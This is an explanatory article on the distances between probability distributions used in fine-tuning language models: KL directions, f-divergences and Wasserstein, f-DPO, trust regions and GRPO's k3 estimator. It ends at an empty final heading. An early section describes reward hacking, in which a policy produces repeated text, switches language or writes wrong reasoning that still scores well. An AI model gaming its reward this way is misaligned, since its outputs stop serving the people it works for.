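# Choosing the distance between probability distributions when fine-tuning language models

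## What job does a distance do in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, improve its mathematics or give it the skills of another model. Most fine-tuning methods compare the probability distribution of the model being trained with a second distribution, which may come from an earlier version of the same model, a different model or a set of example texts. They usually measure how far apart the two are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Alternatives include total variation, the chi-squared divergence and the Wasserstein distance. KL divergence is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two distributions can change its value, but practitioners still call it "KL distance", as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human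 Feedback*.

### A language model as a distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentions a vocabulary of more than 100,000 entries. For a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model gives every entry a probability of coming next. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process until the response ends. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities along the way:

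π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model defines both a distribution over the next token at each position and a distribution over complete responses. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as π.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. It is −Σ p log p, summed over tokens or over whole responses, and is zero when one outcome is certain. Low entropy means the model's continuations are predictable under its own distribution, "not that they are right", as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts it.

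### The main methods of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good responses. It raises the probability the model gives each token of those responses by minimizing a loss, the average negative logarithm of that probability.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

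Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this loop but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, unit tests can serve as the check.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh responses. It takes pairs in which people preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, and minimises

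−log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, often the model as it stood after SFT. The loss falls when the policy raises the preferred response, relative to the reference, by more than it raises the other one.

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's token probabilities. The two models are compared on text that can come from either the teacher or the student. When the student generates the text, researchers call the method on-policy distillation.

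### Penalty, loss and limit

A distance can enter these methods as a penalty, as a loss or as a limit on the size of an update.

The penalty belongs to reinforcement learning. A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a policy that maximises its score without restraint will find responses that score well for bad reasons. This is reward hacking. Lambert describes what such runs can look like: repeated text, sudden changes of language, or mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and extremely wrong. The standard remedy is to subtract a charge for leaving the reference model, so that training maximises

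E[r(x, y)] − β D(π, π_ref).

Here r is the reward, the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy generates, D is the chosen distance and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose D is a KL divergence, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and β is 0.05. A policy 10 nats from its reference then has a penalty of 0.5, so moving that far is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.5. The same trade-off is implicit in DPO, whose loss is derived from this objective with a KL penalty. When β is zero, the objective "makes no reference to the base model", as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and nothing in it discourages the policy from forgetting what it had learned.

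When the distance is used as a loss, training minimises it directly. SFT is the simplest case. The KL divergence from the data distribution to the policy equals the SFT loss minus the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the model, so minimising one minimises the other. Distillation works the same way with a teacher in place of the data. *DeepSeek-V4* describes more than ten specialist teachers, trained for fields such as mathematics and coding, and one student that absorbs their abilities by minimising a weighted sum of KL divergences to all of them. The direction of the divergence can be a setting in the training software. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a package, SWIFT, in which one parameter switches between the two directions of KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

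A distance can be used to set a trust region, which limits how far an update may move the policy from the one that wrote the responses it is training on. In reinforcement learning, a policy writes a batch of responses, and the trainer often makes several updates from that batch. After the first update, the responses no longer come from the current policy, and the estimate of what would improve the reward becomes less reliable the further the policy moves. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a second source of mismatch, which is that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters.

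Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the dominant algorithm of this kind, approximates a trust region by clipping. It divides each sampled token's new probability by its old one. Once this ratio leaves a window around 1, for instance 0.8 to 1.2, the token gives no further incentive to move outward. The total variation between the two next-token distributions equals half the absolute gap between the ratio and 1, averaged over tokens from the old policy, so Qi and colleagues read clipping as a one-sample estimate of total variation. The estimate is rough, because a token that rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the window, though hardly any probability has moved. Clipping also allows a token to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of about 0.81, even though this moves 19 per cent of the probability to other tokens.

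PPO also has a form with an explicit KL penalty between successive policies. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that a KL penalty whose strength varies from sample to sample reproduces the gradient of the clipped version exactly, though the literature usually treats the two as separate algorithms.

A penalty to the reference and a limit on updates differ mainly in which model the current policy is compared with. Comparing it with a frozen reference restrains how far it moves over the whole training run, while comparing it with the policy from a few steps ago restrains only how fast it moves. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes an intermediate approach. It uses a KL penalty but resets the reference to the current policy at regular intervals, so the penalty acts like a trust region.

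### The distances

Reverse KL has the trained model first:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The sum weights each log-ratio by the policy's probability, so the penalty is large when the policy often produces responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Reverse KL is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model. Responses that the policy no longer produces add nothing directly to the sum.

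Forward KL puts the trained model second, as in KL(π_ref‖π), or KL(data‖π) in SFT. Its weights come from the other distribution, and it becomes infinite when the policy gives zero probability to something that distribution contains. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) derives a lower bound that shows how this happens. If a region holds a share a of the data and the model gives it probability b, forward KL is at least a log(a/b) + (1−a) log[(1−a)/(1−b)], which grows without limit, but slowly, as b shrinks to zero. For a region with a tenth of the data, the bound is 0.37 nats when b is one in a thousand and 1.06 nats when b is one in a million. Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so forward KL is rarely infinite in training, and the practical effect is a moderate penalty that grows as b shrinks.

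Reverse KL is commonly called mode-seeking because it tolerates concentration on some peaks of a target, while forward KL is called mode-covering because it favours some probability on all of them. Writers do not use the labels "forward" and "reverse" consistently. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies "forward" to KL(π‖π_ref), which Lambert calls reverse.

Both directions belong to a larger family. Write u for the probability ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), and take any convex function f with f(1) = 0. The average of f(u) over responses from the reference model, E_ref[f(u)], is an f-divergence. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, write the penalised objective for the whole family and list the usual members:

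- f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives forward KL.
- f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives total variation. It equals half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other.
- f(u) = (u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. Large ratios weigh heavily in it: a response that the policy has made 100 times as likely enters with f(u) = 9,801, against about 461 under reverse KL.
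- f(u) = ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is the mean of two KL divergences, one from each distribution to the average of both. Wu and colleagues leave out the factor ½, so their values are twice the usual ones.

Some of these quantities bound others. Pinsker's inequality, which Qi and colleagues use to justify KL-based trust regions, states that the square of total variation is at most half the KL divergence. A small KL therefore guarantees a small total variation. A small total variation doesn't guarantee a small KL, because putting a tiny probability on an outcome to which the other distribution gives zero probability makes KL infinite but barely changes total variation.

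All f-divergences depend only on the probabilities of tokens or responses, not on what they mean. The Wasserstein distance adds information about meaning through a ground cost c(a, b), assigned to moving one unit of probability from item a to item b. For tokens, c(a, b) might be the distance between their embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent them. A transport plan T specifies how much probability moves from each a to each b, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest total Σ T(a, b) c(a, b) among all plans that turn one distribution into the other.

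### A four-word example

Suppose a reference model has a vocabulary of four words, cat, kitten, dog and table, and gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Policy A swaps the probabilities of cat and kitten, giving (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). Policy B swaps those of cat and table, giving (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). Policy A would still usually complete "The vet examined the" sensibly, but policy B usually would not.

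For policy A, the probability ratios are 1/7 for cat, 7 for kitten and 1 for the other two words. Reverse KL is 0.7 log 7 − 0.1 log 7, or 1.17 nats. Total variation is 0.6, since 60 per cent of the probability has moved from cat to kitten. Chi-squared is 0.7 × (1/7 − 1)² + 0.1 × (7 − 1)², or 4.11. Policy B has the same ratios with kitten and table exchanged. Those two words have equal probability under the reference, so every f-divergence has the same value for both policies.

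Suppose the ground distance is 0.2 from cat to kitten and 1 from cat to table, with no shorter route through another word. Policy A moves 0.6 of the probability a distance of 0.2, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.12. Policy B moves the same amount a distance of 1, which gives 0.6.

| Distance | Symmetric? | Upper bound | Infinite when | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | No | None | The policy allows what the reference rules out | 1.17 | 1.17 |
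| Forward KL | No | None | The policy rules out what the reference allows | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Chi-squared | No | None | The policy allows what the reference rules out | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| Total variation | Yes | 1 | Never | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | Yes | log 2, about 0.69 | Never | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wasserstein | If the ground cost is | The largest ground cost | Never, if all costs are finite | 0.12 | 0.6 |

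The two KL directions are equal here only because each policy swaps two of the reference's probabilities. For a policy that sharpens the existing peak, (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), reverse KL is 0.25 nats and forward KL is 0.46, so reverse KL penalizes this loss of variety less.

A value of β means little without the name of the distance. At β = 0.05, the penalty for moving to policy A is 0.058 units of reward under reverse KL, 0.21 under chi-squared and 0.03 under total variation. Changing the distance while keeping β fixed therefore also changes the strength of the penalty. Entropy can't replace a distance either, because both policies have exactly the same entropy as the reference, 0.94 nats.

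### From single tokens to whole responses

The example covers one choice of token, but a response may contain thousands. A distance can compare distributions over the next token or over whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The KL divergence between two distributions over responses therefore equals the expected sum of the next-token KL divergences along a response. For reverse KL, the expectation is over responses sampled from the policy.

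Some other distances do not add up across positions like this. Suppose a model makes the shift from the reference to policy A at ten independent positions. Reverse KL over the whole sequence is ten times 1.17, or 11.7 nats. Chi-squared multiplies and reaches about 12 million. Total variation rises from 0.6 to about 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, so it is almost the same for ten such changes as for a hundred. The Wasserstein distance does add if the ground cost between two sequences is the sum of the costs at each position, which gives 1.2 for this shift and 6 for the shift to policy B. A penalty that is mild on single tokens can therefore be prohibitively large or nearly constant on whole responses.

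In real text the positions are also not independent, because a different token early in a response changes the context for every later token. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore argues against giving every position the same allowance.

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training software estimates the sequence-level penalty from samples. A common method, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the log-ratio log π(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ) of each token the policy produced. The penalty is spread over the tokens, while the reward model's score is given only at the end of the response. A single log-ratio can be negative, although KL never is. For policy A, the log-ratio is log 7 = 1.95 when it writes "kitten" and −1.95 when it writes "cat"; the average is 1.17. Comparing the full next-token distributions at each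 position instead takes more memory but removes part of the noise. *DeepSeek-V4* reports choosing this method for distillation because the one-token estimate often made training unstable.

### Standard practice in 2026

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty between the policy and a reference model, generally in the reverse direction. Other regularisers, Lambert says, tend to appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. The KL penalty came from optimal control, and researchers applied it to dialogue systems before large language models existed.

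The way β is set has changed more than the choice of distance. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies the book, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence and used a controller that raised or lowered β by up to 2 per cent per step to stay near it. Practitioners now tend to use a small constant β, and the lecture gives 0.05 as the setting in one open training library.

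Training on verifiable rewards has moved away from the KL penalty. In December 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) still described KL regularisation as ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models. Lambert's lecture, however, describes many reasoning recipes with no KL term and says that the penalty is disappearing from recipes for agents, models that act through tools over many turns. The two main reasons in his account are that a check on a final answer is harder to exploit than a reward model, and that in long agent runs the more pressing danger is drift from the policy that generated the text. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model of that name, says that its developers removed the KL term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, limits updates with an approximation of total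 variation. Lambert, who worked on it, says in the lecture that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

A recipe that drops the penalty can still use distances. *GLM-5* clips probability ratios during reinforcement learning, then finishes training with on-policy distillation from the model's own earlier checkpoints, using the log-ratio between teacher and student as the training signal. This last stage is meant to recover skills that earlier stages eroded.

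## What policy does each penalty aim for?

For most f-divergences, the penalised objective E[r] − βD has a single best policy for each prompt. Training would reach this policy, called the target distribution, if the model could represent any distribution and optimisation were perfect. A short calculation gives its exact form, which shows how each divergence turns differences in reward into differences in probability.

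### Deriving the optimum

We assume that the reference model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, as language models normally do. Raising the probability of response y adds reward at the rate r(y) and changes the penalty at the rate β f′(u), where u is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) and f′ is the slope of f. The net gain per unit of probability is therefore r(y) − β f′(u).

At the optimum, this net gain is the same for every response that keeps any probability. If it were not, moving probability from a response with a lower gain to one with a higher gain would improve the objective. Call the shared value λ. Solving r(y) − β f′(u) = λ for the ratio gives

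π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β ),

where (f′)⁻¹ takes a slope and returns the ratio at which f has that slope.

The term λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Raising it lowers the ratios, so only one value works, as Wu and colleagues prove. The formula compares each reward with λ. If every response to a prompt earned 5 more units of reward, λ would rise by 5 and the policy would stay the same. This is convenient for human preference data, which reveal only differences in reward.

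The formula requires f′ to be invertible, meaning that each slope corresponds to exactly one ratio. Total variation does not meet this requirement because its slope is −½ for every ratio below 1 and +½ for every ratio above 1, so its optimum needs a separate argument.

### Exponential, reciprocal and linear

For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, and the optimal ratio is exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the ratio by e^(1/β).

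For forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u, so the ratio is β/(λ − r), where λ is above the highest reward. A poor response loses probability slowly, in inverse proportion to the gap between λ and its reward. A response whose reward is close to λ can become much more likely.

For chi-squared, f′(u) = 2(u − 1), so the probability ratio is 1 + (r − λ)/(2β), or zero where that expression is negative. Where the ratio is positive, it increases linearly with reward.

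Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, derive a one-parameter family that connects these shapes:

u = [1 + (a − 1)(r − λ)/β]^(1/(a − 1)).

The ratio is linear with a cut-off at zero when a = 2, becomes exponential as a approaches 1, and becomes reciprocal as a approaches 0. The optimal policy can give a response zero probability when a is above 1, but not when a is between 0 and 1.

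The slope of f at zero determines whether the optimal policy can give a response zero probability. Under reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon, f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. If rewards are finite, removing the last of a response's probability would therefore add more to the penalty than to the expected reward. The chi-squared slope at zero is −2, so the policy gives zero probability to every response with a reward of λ − 2β or less. Chi-squared preference optimisation, a method for limiting reward hacking, adds a reverse KL term to chi-squared, which makes the slope infinite again.

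### Three responses worked by hand

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely response has the lowest reward.

With β = 1, reverse KL multiplies the reference probabilities by 1, e and e², giving 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, then divides each by their sum, 2.154. For forward KL, λ must satisfy 0.6/λ + 0.3/(λ − 1) + 0.1/(λ − 2) = 1, and trial and error gives 2.208. For chi-squared, λ equals the reference model's average reward, 0.5, as long as no response reaches the cut-off. The ratios are then 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75.

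With β = 0.1, the same λ would give the first response a chi-squared ratio of −1.5, so its ratio is set to zero. Solving for λ using the other two responses gives λ = 0.95, and their ratios are 1.25 and 6.25.

| Penalty | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum with an average reward of 1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) | (0, 0.0001, 0.9999) | (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), β = 1 |
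| Forward KL | (0.27, 0.25, 0.48) | (0.03, 0.03, 0.94) | (0.33, 0.29, 0.39), β = 1.26 |
| Chi-squared | (0.45, 0.375, 0.175) | (0, 0.375, 0.625) | (0.22, 0.49, 0.29), β = 0.40 |

Forward KL puts the most probability on the best response at β = 1, but reverse KL does at β = 0.1. The penalties' shapes diverge away from the reference, so no fixed conversion between their values of β makes them equally strong everywhere. Close to the reference, a conversion works because only the curvature of f at u = 1 matters. That curvature is 1 for both KL directions and 2 for chi-squared, so a chi-squared penalty with a given β acts like a KL penalty with twice that β.

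Some authors leave the factor of ½ out of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which also changes the strength of the penalty. In this example at β = 1, the best response gets probability 0.95 with the factor and 0.77 without it.

The last column of the table is a fairer comparison because each β there gives the same average reward, so the remaining differences come from the shape of the penalty. Forward KL keeps the most probability on the worst response and also increases the best response's probability the most, to 3.9 times its reference value. Chi-squared increases it to only 2.9 times the reference value and gets more of its reward from the middle response.

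Changing the divergence is also equivalent to changing the reward. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the optimum under any of these penalties is the reverse KL optimum for a transformed reward, β log u plus a constant, where u is the ratio under that penalty. In the example, both gaps in reward are 1. At β = 1, forward KL in effect changes them to 0.60 and 1.76, which stretches the top gap, while chi-squared changes them to 0.51 and 0.34, which compresses it. The transformation depends on λ, and hence on the rewards of all the other responses to the prompt.

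### From an optimal policy to a preference loss

The formula also works backwards. Any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal for the reward r(y) = β f′(u) + λ. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, used this to extend DPO to other divergences, and called the result f-DPO. They assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). Both responses answer the same prompt and share the same λ, which cancels in the subtraction. What remains is the loss

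−log σ( β f′(u⁺) − β f′(u⁻) ),

where u⁺ and u⁻ are the ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. Reverse KL turns the slopes into logarithms and gives ordinary DPO. Forward KL puts β/u⁻ − β/u⁺ inside σ.

With reverse KL, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by a normalising constant Z. Wang and colleagues first write the optimum for other divergences in the same way, as π_ref (f′)⁻¹(r/β)/Z, and find that Z no longer cancels when two responses are compared. For reverse KL, log(uZ) splits into log u + log Z, where u is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference probability, and log Z cancels. For other divergences Z stays inside f′, and estimating it would require many sampled responses per prompt.

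Dividing by Z is the wrong operation for penalties other than reverse KL. For chi-squared at β = 1 in the three-response example, it gives the policy (0.48, 0.36, 0.16), which scores 0.608 on the penalised objective, while the true optimum scores 0.6125. The constant must instead enter as λ, subtracted from the reward before taking the inverse slope, and in that form it cancels.

The backward step fails when a response has zero probability. In the example at β = 0.1, chi-squared gives the first response zero probability, and would do so for any reward up to 0.75, so that reward cannot be recovered from the policy. Wang and colleagues therefore exclude chi-squared and total variation. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) later showed that, for a smooth f whose slope has a limit at zero, the f-DPO loss is valid if and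 only if that limit is minus infinity. They also showed that f need not be convex.

Their second result is that the same loss, which involves only the responses in the data set, also follows from a weaker objective that penalises changes only to those responses. The optima of the weaker objective can be very different from those of the original. With reverse KL, the penalty term u log u is smallest at u = 1/e, where a response has about 37 per cent of its reference probability. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, an optimum of the weaker objective cuts every response in the data to that level or below, including the preferred ones. Practitioners do see the probability of preferred responses fall during DPO.

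Pipano and colleagues proposed f(u) = ½(log u)², which is smallest at u = 1, and named the resulting loss SquaredPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those of the original model. After one epoch, or pass through the data, SquaredPO won 50.8 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 51.8 per cent. After four epochs, SquaredPO still won 51.0 per cent, while DPO had fallen to 34.7 per cent. Both runs used β = 0.01, a usual setting for DPO. However, SquaredPO behaves like DPO with β replaced by β/u, so it restrains the policy more as a response loses probability, and DPO with a larger β would be a fairer comparison. The slope of f, (log u)/u, peaks at u = e, so raising a preferred response beyond about 2.7 times its reference probability lowers the reward that the loss assigns to it.

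### The f-DPO experiments of 2023 and a later re-run

Wang and colleagues tested f-DPO on models small and old by current standards. In the first test, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews using the IMDB data set, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. With β = 0.1, f-DPO reached a given reward at a smaller divergence from the reference than PPO did, although PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Entropy was lowest under reverse KL, higher under Jensen-Shannon and highest under forward KL.

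The second test used Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, and Anthropic HH, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. For each test prompt, the researchers sampled 25 responses and measured their variety by entropy and by self-BLEU, which rises as the responses share more wording. They also tried α-divergences, which range from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. These correspond to a = 1 − α in Latham and Moharrami's family.

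Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with the same model and data in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. They replaced accuracy on preference pairs with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's reply to the one people had preferred in the data. The two studies' entropy figures are on different scales.

| Penalty | Accuracy, 2023 | Entropy, 2023 | Self-BLEU, 2023 | Win rate, 2025 | Entropy, 2025 |
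|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 52.0% | 2.72 |
| α = 0.1 | – | – | – | 47.5% | 3.13 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | – | – |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | – | – |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | – | – |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 34.5% | 3.35 |

In both studies, forward KL gave the most varied responses and the weakest alignment with preferences. Its accuracy in the 2023 study was only a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Results for Jensen-Shannon were less consistent, with slightly more entropy than reverse KL in the 2023 study and slightly less in the 2025 one.

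Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended, multi-turn questions with GPT-4 as the judge. On this benchmark, f-DPO matched or beat PPO. Jensen-Shannon did better than reverse KL, despite its slightly lower accuracy on preference pairs, and forward KL did worst.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the divergence. Kim and colleagues used the same β, learning rate and batch size for every loss, so the penalties differed in strength. f-DPO defines the Jensen-Shannon penalty without the factor of ½, and in that form it has half the curvature of KL near the reference. A weaker penalty would produce the lower entropy seen in the re-run, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

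Changing f in f-DPO changes the optimal policy, but Kim and colleagues also built a family of losses that all have the same optimum as DPO. These losses differ only in how much weight each preference pair gets during training. The best of them raised the win rate from 48.5 to 57.0 per cent and entropy from 2.80 to 3.01. This gain in win rate was larger than that from any change of divergence in their f-DPO comparison. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from how the models were trained rather than from the optimal policies.

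Wang and colleagues argue that divergence also matters for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They prove that one policy's calibration error exceeds another's by at most 2√(2 KL), averaged over prompts. Since the error can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only when the KL is below 0.125 nats, and the KL over whole responses is often far larger after fine-tuning. In their experiments, the error grew during training, but it grew less with a larger β.

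### Learning the target from fresh preferences

All of this assumes a known reward or a fixed set of preferences. In online RLHF, people keep comparing new pairs of responses generated by the policy. The reward estimate improves as labels arrive, and the policy becomes optimal for the latest estimate. In 2026, Wu and colleagues gave the first performance guarantees for this process under general f-divergences. The guarantees require f′ to be invertible and f to have an infinite slope at zero, which excludes pure chi-squared and total variation.

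The first algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of the responses that are most uncertain given the data. Its regret is the shortfall from the best policy on the penalised objective, summed over T rounds. Regret grows as O(log T), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This rate treats the complexity of the reward model as a constant, but for rewards that are linear in known features, the complexity term can itself grow with log T.

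The bonus takes a lot of computation, so a second algorithm omits it. This algorithm samples more often where a small error in the estimated reward would change the optimal policy most. The derivative of (f′)⁻¹ measures this sensitivity. After T rounds, the algorithm's remaining shortfall is O(1/T).

The choice of f changes a constant in the regret bound but neither rate. The constant is the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)), where f″ is the second derivative of f. This expression measures how sensitive a response's probability is, in relative terms, to an error in the reward. For reverse KL it is always 1. For forward KL it equals u, so the constant is the largest ratio that any optimal policy reaches, which is 4.8 at β = 1 and 9.4 at β = 0.1 in the three-response example. For the mixture u log u + (u − 1)², the expression is 1/(1 + 2u), which is always below 1.

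A smaller constant gives a tighter bound, but it is weak evidence for choosing the mixture. Doubling f for reverse KL would also halve its constant, which is the same as doubling β. The mixture adds a second penalty to reverse KL, so at equal β its optimum lies closer to the reference and is easier to learn. Regret is also measured against each penalty's own optimum, so a policy can approach that optimum quickly even if people would prefer the optimum of a different penalty.

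Wu and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation. They simulated a choice among ten fixed responses, with a reward that had 25 unknown parameters, and used no language model. Averaged over five runs, the mixture ended with a smaller shortfall than reverse KL, as expected from the constants. The program had to solve for λ numerically for each prompt, which is easy with ten responses, but a language model has far too many possible responses to sum over.

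## Is the divergence written down the one that is trained?

Training software uses sampled responses to estimate the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and the usual estimates measure KL divergence well. But training depends on the gradient of the divergence, or how it changes as the model's parameters change. Some programs that measure reverse KL correctly use the gradient of forward KL instead, and others apply no penalty.

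### Three estimates of KL

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways of estimating KL(π‖π_ref) from samples of π. As before, u is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). For one sample, the estimates are:

- k1 = log u
- k2 = ½(log u)²
- k3 = 1/u − 1 + log u

k1 is the log-ratio introduced earlier, which is correct on average but noisy. k2 is never negative. Its average is a different f-divergence, which has the same curvature as KL where the two distributions meet and so nearly equals KL when they are close.

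k3 adds 1/u − 1 to k1. Under the policy, the average of 1/u is Σ π(y) × π_ref(y)/π(y) = 1, so the extra term averages to zero and the estimate remains correct. The term is large when log u is very negative, which cancels part of the noise.

Schulman tested the estimates on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives each estimate's bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL.

| Estimate | Bias, KL = 0.005 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.5 |
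|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

Schulman concluded that k3 seemed strictly better than the others. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026, first posted in October 2025) gives a counterexample in which the sampled distribution is much narrower than the reference. The true KL was 1.13. In four runs of 10,000 samples, the standard deviation of k1 stayed near 0.7, while that of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 26.7. Rare samples with a huge 1/u cause the large spread in k3, and a policy that has become much more certain than its reference can also produce such samples.

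### Differentiating an estimate

The average of an estimate depends on the policy in two ways, through the value of each sample and through how often each sample occurs. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. For any estimate k,

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π].

If a developer adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, so it computes only ∇k and omits the second term.

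Working out the first term requires one identity. Since ∇log π = ∇π/π, the average of ∇log π under the policy is Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0. The same identity gives the correct gradient of reverse KL, E_π[log u ∇log π]. The three estimates then give:

- For k1, ∇k1 = ∇log π, which averages to zero.
- For k2, ∇k2 = log u ∇log π, which averages to ∇KL(π‖π_ref), the gradient of reverse KL.
- For k3, ∇k3 = (1 − 1/u) ∇log π. The 1 averages to zero and the rest to −Σ π_ref ∇log π, which is ∇KL(π_ref‖π), the gradient of forward KL.

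An estimate can therefore have the right average but a useless gradient, as k1 does. The gradient of k2 is correct even though k2 is biased. Tang and Munos (2025) derived all three results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, although they call KL(π_ref‖π) "reverse". *EMA Policy Gradient* reaches the same conclusions, and *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) also finds that the usual KL losses are biased when they are computed from sampled responses.

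Tang and Munos describe the penalty from k3 as incidental. It comes entirely from 1/u − 1, a term included to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by 3 would keep the estimate correct on average but triple the penalty in training.

### Which divergence GRPO follows

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek uses to train its models, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Its usual form adds k3 to the loss at each token. Papers that use GRPO generally write the penalty as KL(π‖π_ref). k3 estimates that quantity, but its gradient at each token is that of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π).

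For a single choice among responses, putting k3 in the loss changes the target distribution from the exponential form to the reciprocal one. In the earlier three-response example at β = 1, the best response would end with a probability of 0.48 instead of 0.34. Tang and Munos confirmed the shift in a simulation with 100 possible responses, where training approached the reciprocal target and stalled at a distance from the exponential one. They call the practice a bug, whereas they read *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) as treating it as a design choice. A developer may well want forward KL, but an experiment run this way is then evidence about forward KL rather than reverse KL.

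GRPO's penalty matches forward KL less exactly for long responses. Forward KL over whole responses would compare next-token distributions after text generated by the reference model. GRPO compares them after text generated by the policy, so its penalty does not correspond exactly to any standard divergence between distributions over responses.

Computing k2 token by token gives the correct reverse KL gradient at each position but leaves out each token's effect on the contexts that follow. In their proof that k2 is correct, Liu and colleagues treat the whole response as one choice, which means summing the log-ratios before squaring the total.

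### In the reward or in the loss

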